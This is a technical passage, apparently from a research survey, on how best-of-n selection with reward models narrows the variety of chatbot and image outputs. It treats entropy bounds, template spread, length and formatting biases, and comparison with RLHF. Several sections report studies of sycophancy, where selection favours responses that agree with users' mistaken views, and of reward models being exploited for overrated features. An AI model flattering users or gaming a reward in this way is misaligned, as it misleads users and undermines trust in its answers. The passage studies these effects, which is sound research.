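Short answers lack this reserve. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put open-ended survey questions to chat models 200 times each and counted answers that differed only in case, punctuation or articles as the same. On the question about the most important problem, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an entropy of 4.8 nats, equivalent to about 120 equally common answers, while those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 1.3 nats, equivalent to between three and four. A pool of sixteen answers from Qwen would contain many repeats, and selection could easily reduce the winners to a single answer.

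### Two kinds of entropy

The factor of n gives an exact guarantee for one measure of variety. Min-entropy is −log of the probability of the most likely response, and it is the infinite-order member of the Rényi family. Since selection multiplies no probability by more than n, the most likely winner has a probability of at most n times that of the most likely base response. Taking logarithms,

min-entropy of winners ≥ min-entropy of the base policy − log n.

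Selection can remove at most 2.8 nats of variety at n = 16, 6.9 at n = 1,000 and 11.0 at n = 60,000. A closely related lemma in *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026), a paper on data structures, shows that conditioning on an event of probability q lowers an averaged form of min-entropy by at most log(1/q). Keeping only the top 1/n of responses means conditioning on an event of probability q = 1/n.

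Shannon entropy has no such guarantee, because it also counts the variety among unlikely responses. Selecting for brevity, for example, can reduce it by more than log n. At 0.25 nats per token, the entropy is 200 nats for 800-token answers and 10 nats for 40-token answers. If the base policy writes the two lengths equally often, the entropy of its responses is about 106 nats. With a pool of sixteen, a reward model that scores short answers higher can reduce this to just above 10 nats. Selecting for long answers instead would raise it to nearly 200 nats.

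Selection can remove even more when it favors a single text that is unusually likely under the base policy. Suppose that the base policy gives one fixed refusal in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and that its other responses have a surprisal of 100 nats each. The reward model scores the refusal highest and rates all the others equally, so the program picks among them at random if the refusal is absent. At n = 1,000, the refusal appears in the pool, and is therefore selected, 63 percent of the time. For any large n, a text with a base rate of 1/n can be selected at most about this often (1 − 1/e). Min-entropy falls from 6.9 nats to 0.5, within the guarantee. Shannon entropy falls from about 100 nats to 37, although the KL divergence is only 3.7. Best-of-1,000 raises the chance that two users both receive the refusal from one in a million to 40 percent.

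## How a favored template comes to dominate the selected responses

Most templates stay below the ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)^n because they improve a response's chances of being selected without guaranteeing it. A bulleted answer that gets the facts wrong may still lose to a correct one in prose. How often such a template is selected depends on how common it is among the very highest-scoring responses.

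### Weighting responses by rank

Best-of-n makes a response at rank u, meaning one that beats a share u of the base policy's responses, about n · u^(n−1) times as likely. If a(u) is the share of responses at rank u that have the template, then the template's share of winners is

∫ a(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

As n grows, the winner quickly becomes more likely to come from the very highest-scoring responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of responses about half the time. At n = 1,000, it comes from the top 0.07 percent half the time. Suppose that 60 percent of the top 0.1 percent of responses use bullets, spread evenly within that band. Then about 38 percent of winners at n = 1,000 will use them, even if no other responses do.

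This formula assumes that no two scores tie, but a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 produces many ties. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the exact weight when the program picks at random among tied responses. This weight is (F^n − G^n) / (F − G), where F and G are again the shares of responses that score no higher and strictly lower. If 5 percent of responses get the top grade, each of them becomes at most 20 times as likely, however large n is. A coarse score limits how much variety selection can remove, because the template's share of winners levels off at its share of the top-graded responses as n grows.

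### When a template spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the same result as a covariance. Let g be 1 for responses with the template and 0 for the rest. Then

share of winners − share of base responses = n · Cov(g, u^(n−1)),

where the covariance is over the base policy's responses. The proof is short. All n draws have the same chance of winning, so the template's share of winners is n times the probability that the first draw has the template and beats the other n − 1. A draw at rank u beats them all with probability u^(n−1), so the share is n times the average of g · u^(n−1). The average of u^(n−1) alone is 1/n, and subtracting the base share p leaves the covariance. The proof requires independent draws and a unique top score. It holds for any bounded g, so it also covers attributes that come in degrees, such as how strongly a response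 agrees with the user.

For a template that is either present or absent, the change equals

n · p(1 − p) · (W₁ − W₀),

where W₁ is the average of u^(n−1) among responses with the template and W₀ is the average among the rest. The template spreads if W₁ is larger. At n = 2 these are simply average ranks, so the template gains if a response with it beats a response without it more than half the time. At large n, only the highest ranks contribute much to either average.

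A template can therefore win most comparisons and still lose at large n. The following example adapts one that Shapira and colleagues give for RLHF. Half of the responses use the template, and they all score 1. Of the other half, 1 percent score 2 and the rest score 0. At n = 16, best-of-n selects a templated response from 92 percent of pools, because few pools contain a response that scores 2. At n = 1,000, nearly every pool contains one, and the template's share drops to 0.7 percent. The result would be the same if the top responses scored 200 instead of 2, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

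### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favor sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses supporting the user's mistaken view and 64 correcting it. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

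They then ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. The average score gap therefore predicted the direction of change, although the theory allows that direction to reverse in larger pools.

The instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses. The researchers note that a reward model might have given higher scores for an encouraging or assertive style rather than for agreement itself, and they did not control for length. The estimate of 30 to 40 percent is therefore uncertain. The link between the measured gap and later selection is better supported, because the second test used ordinary responses from a model that was not told to agree or disagree.

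### A template worth one unit of reward

A simple model shows how quickly a template can spread. Suppose that the base policy uses bullets in 10 percent of its responses to a prompt. Scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the average is 0 without bullets and 1 with them. A bulleted response then beats an unbulleted one 76 percent of the time. With p = 0.1 and a bonus of b = 1, the share of winners with bullets is

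∫ n · p · φ(s − b) · [p · Φ(s − b) + (1 − p) · Φ(s)]^(n−1) ds,

taken over all scores s. Here φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ(s) is the probability of a value below s. The factors before the bracket give the density of bulleted responses at score s among the n draws, and the bracketed term is the chance that all the other draws score lower. The table gives the result for this case and two variations.

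| n | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1, wider spread without bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 52% | 27% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 34% | 27% |
| 60,000 | 88% | 47% | 19% |

With a bonus of 1, bulleted responses make up a tenth of all responses but a third of winners at n = 16 and most winners by n = 100. These shares are well below the ceiling, which is 81 percent at n = 16.

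The growth is easier to follow through the odds. Among responses with score s, the odds that a response has bullets are

p/(1 − p) · exp(b · s − b²/2).

With a bonus of 1, each extra unit of score multiplies these odds by about 2.7. The median winning score is about 1.9 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 1,000 and 4.7 at n = 60,000, so the odds keep rising, but ever more slowly. In this model, any positive bonus eventually brings the share close to 100 percent, but with a bonus of 0.5, reaching even 90 percent would take roughly 10^18 samples.

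The size of the bonus matters only relative to the spread of scores for the same prompt. A bonus of 0.5 has the same effect as a bonus of 1 if the standard deviation is also half as large. A small preference for bullets therefore matters most on prompts where the base policy's answers otherwise score about the same.

In this model, selection first makes layouts more varied, then less. Without selection, two answers to the prompt match in layout 82 percent of the time, because most have no bullets. The match rate falls to 50 percent at n = 100 and rises to 79 percent at n = 60,000. The winners are then about as varied in layout as the base policy's responses, but most of them have bullets. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect these changes in variety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that selection can change the shape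 and concentration of a distribution as well as its mean.

The loss of variety is much clearer when the template is already common. If half of the base policy's responses have bullets and the bonus is 1, the share of selected responses with bullets rises to 86 percent at n = 16 and 97 percent at n = 1,000. The chance that two answers match in layout rises from 50 percent to 76 and then 94 percent. The spread of a template therefore reduces variety at once if the template starts out in half or more of the responses, but only after it becomes the majority if it starts out rarer.

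An attribute can also become more common among winners without any bonus of its own. In the earlier case, 10 percent of responses have bullets. Suppose the opening "Great question!" appears in half of the bulleted responses but only 5 percent of the others, and has no effect on the score within either group. It then appears in 9.5 percent of base responses but 37 percent of winners at n = 1,000. An experimenter who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that the phrase raises the reward model's score.

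### Spread and extreme scores

In the last column of the table, the scores of responses without bullets have a standard deviation of 1.2. Bulleted responses still score higher on average, so their share of the selected responses rises at first. But very high scores are more common among responses without bullets because their scores vary more. The bulleted share peaks at about 29 percent near n = 200, falls to 19 percent at n = 60,000, and approaches zero as n grows further. A layout whose share is rising in pools of a hundred could therefore become less common in much larger pools.

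*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyzes the same contest between correct and incorrect answers. When one group has the higher mean μ₁ and the other has the larger standard deviation σ₂, their highest scores should be about level at

n ≈ exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

For the bullets, the formula gives a pool size of about 270,000, more than a thousand times the size at which their share peaks. The formula ignores the sizes of the two groups and estimates only where their highest scores meet, so it would be a poor way to predict when a template's share begins to decline.

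Real reward models do produce scores with unequal spreads, so equal spreads are not a safe assumption. In about 71 percent of the cases the paper examined, correct answers had the higher average score and incorrect answers had the wider spread. Those groups differ in correctness rather than layout, so the figure doesn't show how often a template will rise and then fall.

The normal curve is also only an approximation. For the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the scores of correct answers passed a standard test of normality on 47 percent of math problems, but the scores of incorrect answers passed on only 5 percent. The fit matters because the outcome at large n depends on how fast the frequency of extreme scores declines. Gui and colleagues prove this for a score made up of true quality and an independent error. The same mathematics applies if we replace true quality with the template's bonus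 and the error with everything else that affects the score.

With a 10 percent base rate and a bonus of 1, the template's share of selected responses as n grows depends on how the rest of the score is distributed. If the distribution is normal, the share approaches 100 percent. If it is a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, whose tails shrink at a constant exponential rate, the share levels off at 31 percent. If it is a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, extreme scores are so common in both groups that the bonus hardly affects which response wins, and the share eventually returns to 10 percent. Real pools may be too small to come close to these limits. Still, two reward models that give bullets the same average bonus could produce very different amounts of uniformity.

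Gui and colleagues also prove that a template's share of winners can change direction no more often than a(u) does. If the template becomes steadily more common as rank rises, its share never falls as n grows. If it is most common at some middle rank, its share can change direction at most once, from rising to falling. In other cases the share can change direction more than once, contrary to a stronger claim by Khalaf and colleagues that any bounded quantity has at most one turning point under best-of-n. Suppose that a template appears in every response between the 50th and 90th percentiles, in every response in the top 0.01 percent, and in no others. Its share of winners is 40 percent at n = 1, 60 percent at n = 3, 1 percent at n = 50 and over 99.9 percent at n = 100,000. A researcher who stopped at n = 50 would conclude that selection had almost eliminated the template.

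### A template that improves answers

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why bullets raise the score, so the winners are equally uniform whether bullets improve the answers or the reward model overrates them. If bullets make answers easier to use, and this is worth one unit of true quality, they appear in 71 percent of winners at n = 1,000 and add an average of 0.71 units to the winners' quality, compared with 0.1 units before selection. If bullets are useless and the reward model overrates them by one unit, they still appear in 71 percent of winners but add nothing to quality.

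A reward model's preference for a template may also be partly justified. Suppose bullets improve a response by half a unit but raise its reward by a full unit. At n = 1,000, they would appear in 71 percent of winners, compared with 34 percent under an accurate reward model. Only the difference of 37 percentage points is due to exploitation of the reward model's error.

### Uniformity within a prompt and across prompts

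So far the model has covered only one prompt. Answers to different prompts also become more alike if the reward model favors the same template on most of them and the base policy sometimes uses that template for those prompts.

Let w_i be the template's share of winners for prompt i, and let w̄ be the average over many prompts. Two runs of prompt i match, meaning that both have the template or both lack it, with probability w_i² + (1 − w_i)². Winners for two different prompts match with an average probability of w̄² + (1 − w̄)². A little algebra connects the two:

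average match within a prompt = average match across prompts + 2 · Var(w_i).

Here Var(w_i) is the variance of the template's share across prompts. If selection shifts that share in the same direction for every prompt, the variance stays small, and answers become more alike both within and across prompts. If it shifts the share in opposite directions for different prompts, the variance grows, and the answers to each prompt can become uniform without answers to different prompts becoming more alike.

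Suppose the base policy uses bullets in half of its responses to every prompt. On some prompts the reward model adds one unit for bullets, and on the rest it adds one unit for prose. At n = 1,000, the selected response to each prompt has the favored layout 97 percent of the time.

| Prompts where the reward model favors bullets | Winners with bullets | Match, same prompt | Match, different prompts |
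|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| 80% | 78% | 94% | 66% |
| Half | 50% | 94% | 50% |

The last row shows why an overall average can mislead. The percentage of winners with bullets would stay at 50 percent as n increased, even though nearly every prompt had settled on a single layout. An experimenter could detect this only by running each prompt several times or by recording which layout each kind of prompt favors.

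The sycophancy results suggest a similar split. If a reward model favors agreement on 35 percent of prompts and correction on the rest, stronger selection should make the response to each user more predictable without making agreement universal. With the same base rate and bonus as in the table, the selected responses would either both agree with the user or both correct the user in 54 percent of prompt pairs, barely more than without selection. Agreement would dominate across prompts only if the reward model favored it on most of them, which none of the three models that Shapira and colleagues tested did.

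Length and layout are better candidates for a template that spreads across prompts, since longer answers and lists can suit many subjects. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models may overvalue features including length, list structure, technical jargon and sycophancy, and may favor lists even where prose would suit the prompt better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models can rely on several correlated features at once, and that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to be linked to corrections for length. If the same combination earns extra reward on recipes, legal questions and condolence letters, the selected responses will share several features.

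## What has been measured in selected responses as the pool grows

In the simple model of bulleted answers, a layout that adds one standard deviation to the reward rises from 10 percent of responses to 71 percent of winners at n = 1,000. Experiments with real language models and reward models have found much smaller shifts, mostly in pools of a few hundred responses or fewer. Nearly all of these experiments pick one winner per prompt and report how often the winners have some attribute, or how much of it they have on average. These figures indicate which way a house style drifts as n rises, but they don't measure how often two people who ask the same question get the same kind of answer.

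### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained reward models to overrate bold text and lists, then measured how often best-of-n selected responses containing them. They began with UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained either feature. They trained one reward model on this filtered data alone and three others on the same data plus a few extra pairs, in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had the bold text or the list. For the model with both biases, the bold pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data and the list pairs 1.4 percent.

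Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and about 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, at temperature 1. When the reward model with both biases was used to select responses, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

These shares are averages over prompts with one winner each, so they concern diversity across prompts. The increase in bold text did not make the winners more alike, because the share with bold text moved from just below half to just above. Two winners for different prompts matched (both had bold text or neither did) 51 percent of the time before the increase and 50 percent after. For lists, the match rate rose from 51 to 54 percent.

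The increases also imply a modest bonus. If the lower figures are the rates without selection and the higher ones come from pools of 16, a bonus of about 0.2 standard deviations would account for both increases in the simple model with normal scores. Larger pools would imply an even smaller bonus. With a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, a bold response would beat a plain one only 56 percent of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same reward model 200 pairs of responses that differed only in bold text, it scored the bold version higher in 83 percent of them.

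The two results are compatible. Responses in a matched pair differ only in whether they use the template, so even a tiny scoring bonus for it can decide the comparison. Responses in a pool also differ in content, length and tone, and those differences usually affect the score more. A template's win rate in matched pairs therefore poorly predicts how common it will become among selected responses.

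The estimate of 0.2 is probably too low, though, because it treats all prompts alike. Some prompts nearly always get a list and others never do, so selection cannot change their layout. If 40 percent of prompts always get lists, 30 percent never do, and the remaining 30 percent are mixed, getting them 57 percent of the time, then the overall share is 57 percent. To raise it to 64.4 percent, selection would have to raise the share on the mixed prompts to 81 percent, which takes a bonus of about 0.65 at n = 16. Two answers to the same mixed prompt would then match in layout 70 percent of the time, up from 51 percent. A seven-point rise in the average could therefore hide a considerable loss of per-prompt diversity on the mixed prompts, which could be detected by repeating the selection several times for each prompt.

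Lists also became more common with the reward model trained only on filtered data. In matched pairs, this model scored the version with a list higher 51 percent of the time, which is essentially chance. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the test may have missed a slight preference for lists. Alternatively, lists may have accompanied something else that raised the score, such as a fuller answer. "Great question!" became more common in this way in the earlier example, although the phrase itself did not raise the score.

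The reward model should also affect which features spread. In matched pairs, the public reward models ArmoRM and FsfairX preferred bold text 98 and 95.5 percent of the time. Their preferences differed more on emoji, which ArmoRM preferred in 55 percent of pairs and FsfairX in 15 percent. Skywork-Critic, another public model, preferred the version with emoji in 97 percent. Two companies that ran best-of-n on the same base policy with different reward models could therefore each end up with a uniform style that differs from the other's.

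### Length

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, followed the length of winners up to n = 256 and compared an ordinary reward model with a corrected version of itself. The reward model turns each response into a vector h and computes the score w · h + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights. To correct for an attribute such as length, the researchers estimate a direction C along which h tends to move as the attribute increases. They then subtract part of w that lies along that direction:

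w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

At λ = 1, changes along C no longer affect the score. The corrected version in the table combines up to four such edits, chosen for the prompts being used from a list that includes length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the pools from prompts people submitted to Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The numbers in the table are the average word counts of the selected responses.

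| Base policy | Reward model | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 246 | 253 | 265 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 221 | 220 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 263 | 263 | 267 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 225 | 218 | 225 |

With the original reward model, a sixteenfold larger pool lengthened the average winner by 19 words (8 percent) for Qwen and by only 4 words for Llama. Claude Sonnet 5, used as an independent judge, rated 65 percent of the Qwen winners unnecessarily verbose at both n = 16 and n = 256. For Llama, the share rose from 70 to 74 percent. The judge's ratings of overall quality did not fall for either model.

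Both versions of the reward model chose from identical pools, so the differences between their selections come entirely from the scores. The gap grew from 25 words at n = 16 to 37 at n = 256 for Qwen, and from 38 to 42 for Llama. Most of the gap was already present at n = 16, which fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the top score rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

The smallest pool held 16 responses, so the total effect of selection on length is uncertain. If length rises in proportion to the expected top score, Qwen's average without selection would be about 214 words. But in a training experiment that Liu and colleagues also ran on Arena prompts, the same model averaged 274 words before training, more than any of the averages for selected responses. The two experiments may have used different prompts, which could explain the discrepancy. If the prompts were the same,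 selection first shortened the answers and then lengthened them slightly as the pool grew. Measuring average length at n = 1 in the same pools would show the total effect.

An average length can't show whether lengths became more alike, but the correlation between reward score and length within each prompt's pool can help. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed this correlation for pools of 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. This was part of a survey of five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

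The correlation between score and length gives a rough prediction of how much longer selected responses will be. If score and length follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the selected response is on average ρ · m standard deviations longer than the mean response, where m is the expected top score in the pool, in standard deviations above the mean score. The value of m is 2.34 at n = 64 and 3.24 at n = 1,000.

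| Reward model | Average within-prompt correlation | Predicted shift in length, n = 64 | Predicted shift in length, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | +0.39 | +0.54 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

The predicted shifts in length are small even at n = 1,000, and with one of the five reward models the selected responses would become shorter. The effect on variety is smaller still, because in this statistical model selection removes at most a share ρ² of the variance in length, however large the pool. The remaining variation is unrelated to the score. With a correlation of 0.168, repeated answers to a prompt would be slightly longer but would keep at least 97 percent of their variance in length.

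The loss could be larger for two reasons. First, the figures in the table are averages, so positive and negative correlations cancel. If ρ were 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, the average would be only 0.1, but selection could remove 17 percent of the variance. Second, a reward model might score medium-length responses highest, which would narrow the range of lengths without producing any correlation. Fein and colleagues give some reason to suspect this with a test on grade-school math questions. They compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about 171 words and with a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. Several of the newer reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one less often when it was padded, even though most of them gave slightly higher scores to longer responses on AlpacaEval.

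Correlations between length and reward score can mislead when they mix responses to different prompts. On the AlpacaEval responses, Fein and colleagues found an average correlation size of 0.32 when they pooled all the prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and also get high scores, which raises the pooled correlation but doesn't affect best-of-n, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. A correction from earlier work cut the pooled correlation to 0.04 but slightly raised the within-prompt one, to 0.12. Someone who checked only the pooled figure would wrongly conclude that the reward model no longer selected for length.

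### Confident phrasing and familiar styles

The same survey also found preferences in phrasing that could be more important than those in length and bold text. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it carried the hedge. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

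The second result is stronger evidence than a win rate in matched pairs, because the penalty for hedging had to outweigh a difference in correctness. The effect also had the same direction for every reward model and across many subjects, a consistency required for a template to spread across prompts. Best-of-n is therefore likely to make answers sound more confident on most factual questions, if the base policy hedges only some of the time. The survey did not vary n for this test, so it is unknown how quickly answers change as n grows. The test also used short answers with a single stock hedge, which probably makes hedging more conspicuous than it would be in a long response.

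Reward models may also favor the writing style of particular language models. To test this, the researchers took 4,800 responses by 24 models and computed how probable each response was under ten language models. For each of the ten, they subtracted the typical value for the other nine, so a high score means the response reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. The correlation between this score and the reward had an average absolute value of only about 0.1. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation was positive with all five reward models and ranged from 0.18 to 0.37.

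If that preference holds within pools, switching to another of these reward models would not avoid it, since they all favor the same style. However, these correlations combine responses to different prompts, as the misleading length correlation did, so the effect on best-of-n may be much smaller. A pool from a single base policy also varies less in style than responses by 24 models. The evidence does not show that best-of-n makes writing converge on the favored style.

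### Agreement with the user

The experiments on stance mostly concern sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select the best response from pools that doubled in size from 1 to 32. The responses came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. One test gave the model poems the user had attributed to the wrong poet and counted how often the response repeated the error. Another asked trivia questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, and measured how much the hint changed accuracy.

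Both kinds of sycophancy fell as n grew, but selection could have reduced them further. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The overall effect of selection on sycophancy was mixed, which the researchers attribute partly to agreement being only one of several features that the reward model scores highly.

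The trivia result also matters for diversity, because if hints change the answers less, users with different beliefs get more similar answers to the same question. This reduces variety in stance, but it is also an improvement because trivia questions have right answers. The same measurement would be harder to judge on a contested question.

The small size of these effects fits other evidence in the paper. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected human choices with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. This is about the same advantage as the 0.2 bonus estimated for bold text,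 although that bonus describes a reward model rather than human judgments.

Sharma and colleagues also selected from pools of 4,096, but they told the model to write sycophantic responses to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. They then measured how often selection still picked a truthful response. Selected responses became more truthful as the pool grew. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the response selected at n = 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal selector that always prefers a truthful response.

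Comparing these two numbers shows how often the pool lacked a correction and how often the reward model failed to choose one. The ideal selector returns a sycophantic response only if all 4,096 are sycophantic, so about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions produced no correction. For roughly another half, the pool contained at least one correction, but the reward model scored a sycophantic response higher. Both figures are rough, because each of the eight difficulty levels had only about 33 misconceptions if the levels were about equal in size. The model was also instructed to flatter the user. An ordinary base policy would correct the user more often, and its pools would seldom lack a truthful response.

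The direction can depend on the prompt, as Shapira and colleagues found, and Fein and colleagues found that the preference for agreement also differs widely between reward models. They took questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer at these rates:

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
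|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 63% |

The last two reward models scored the answer that agreed with the user higher on more than half of the questions. Unlike the three models that Shapira and colleagues tested, a reward model like these might make agreement dominate across prompts when used for selection. These tests compared short answers such as "The answer is 12", so they show which answers the reward models score higher but not how often full responses would agree with the user after selection.

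### Vocabulary and repeated runs

Wording has received less attention at large n. Kirk and colleagues measured word sequences and embeddings at n = 16 in a comparison with RLHF. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) used pools of only two to four responses. Watermarking alters a model's word choices so that software can later recognize the text as machine-made, but it can also make the model less truthful or less safe. Selecting the best watermarked response with a reward model largely reversed these effects.

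A loss of vocabulary would be hard to detect with pools this small, so finding the same variety of words at n = 1 and n = 2 would be very weak evidence about large pools. At n = 2, selection can at most double the probability of any response, and the KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.19 nats. The bulleted layout with a bonus of 1 would rise from 10 percent of responses to only about 15 percent.

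The watermarking experiments illustrate the opposite extreme, a pool with no variety before selection. One standard scheme replaces the random numbers used to draw tokens with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding text. With a fixed key, the model gives the same response every time it gets the same prompt, so all the candidates in a best-of-n pool are identical. The watermarking scheme causes this uniformity, not the reward model. Verma and colleagues had to restore some randomness before selection could work.

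None of these text experiments measured how much the winners of separate large pools for the same prompt differ from each other, so they don't show whether a thousand users who ask the same question would get nearly the same advice at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues studied much larger pools, up to n = 60,000, but measured reward scores rather than the variety of the winners. The measured trends in bold text, length and agreement are also hard to extend from tens or hundreds of responses to thousands, because a template's share can switch between rising and falling as n grows.

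Splitting existing pools into separate groups would provide some of the missing measurements without generating new responses. Each pool of 4,096 that Sharma and colleagues generated would give sixteen independent winners at n = 256, or four at n = 1,024. Each pool of 256 in *BiasReducer* would give sixteen winners at n = 16 for ordinary Arena prompts, both with and without the correction. Comparing winners with and without the correction would directly test whether a reward model's preference for length or formatting reduces per-prompt diversity.

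### Images

Best-of-n works much the same way for images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so different starting noise gives a different image for the same text prompt. A second model, usually called a verifier, scores the images, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Loss of diversity may be easier to notice in images than in text, since a viewer can see sixteen pictures at a glance.

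*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) generates many drafts using little computation, selects one, and applies the full computation only to that one. The first selection method had a vision-language model rate each draft from 1 to 10. More than 80 percent of prompts produced a tie for the top rating, and for roughly 30 percent of prompts at least 20 drafts shared it. Picking at random among tied drafts preserves their variety, as it does for tied text responses.

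The researchers then used a procedure that distinguishes more finely between drafts. It keeps the better-rated half, compares neighbors in the ranking head to head, keeps the better half again and finally compares every remaining pair. This should find better images, but it may also remove the variety that came from choosing randomly among tied drafts. If twenty drafts are about equally good and the verifier scores warm lighting slightly higher, random choice returns a mixture, while repeated comparisons could return a warmly lit draft nearly every time.

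Rawal and colleagues report that their method improved scores more where it increased the variety of the candidate images, with a correlation of 0.75. This makes sense, since a varied pool gives the verifier more to choose from. The result does not show that the selected images are varied, because the verifier could still choose the same kind of image every time from a large, varied pool.

Selected outputs can each score high on originality and still resemble one another. Suppose that most of the base policy's lighthouse images are photographs at sunset, and a few are neon drawings. A verifier that rates each image for originality scores the neon drawings highly because they look unlike the usual lighthouse. In a large pool, the winner is almost always a neon drawing. Each winner is more original than a typical image from the base policy, but the winners look alike when viewed together.

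A short calculation shows how the two can separate. Describe each image by a vector x, let a be the vector of an ordinary image and let m be the average of the winners. If originality is squared distance from a, then

average originality = |m − a|² + V

average squared distance between two independent winners = 2V,

where V is the average squared distance of the winners from m. Before selection, suppose that m equals a and V is 1. Average originality is then 1, and the average squared distance between two images is 2. If selection moves m two units away from a and cuts V to 0.25, originality rises to 4.25 while the distance between winners falls to 0.5. The images have moved away from the ordinary together.

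The same thing can happen with ratings of realism or beauty, because each rating also covers a single image. *Flash-BoN* cites earlier work by Ma and colleagues for the precaution of evaluating the winners with a different verifier, but this does not help if that verifier also scores images one at a time.

Precision and recall, which compare a set of generated images with a reference collection, can detect a loss of diversity. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble something in the collection, and recall is the share of the collection that resembles something generated. If every image selected for the prompt "a dog" showed a well-lit golden retriever, precision could be close to 100 percent, but recall would be very low because none of the selected images would resemble the collection's terriers, greyhounds or blurry snapshots.

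## How selection compares with the narrowing caused by RLHF

A developer can use a reward model to pick responses from a pool or to train the language model itself, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The trained model then needs to generate only one response per prompt. Selection doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the outputs in the same way.

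### Two ways to reweight the same responses

RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before RLHF. A small β makes it cheap to move away from that model. The ideal solution has a known form, which we can compare with the one for best-of-n when responses are rare and scores do not tie:

RLHF target = base probability · exp(r/β) / Z

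best-of-n = base probability · n · u^(n−1)

Here r is the response's score, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and u is again the share of base-policy responses that the response beats.

The RLHF target depends on how far apart the scores are, while best-of-n depends only on their order. Suppose the base policy answers the beginner's question with "Python" half the time and "JavaScript" the other half, and "Python" scores 0.01 higher. With β = 0.1, the RLHF target returns "Python" 52 percent of the time. Best-of-16 returns "Python" unless all sixteen draws are "JavaScript", which happens in one pool out of 65,536. If the gap were 1 instead of 0.01, the odds of "Python" under RLHF would rise to about 22,000 to 1, but best-of-16 would return "Python" just as often as before.

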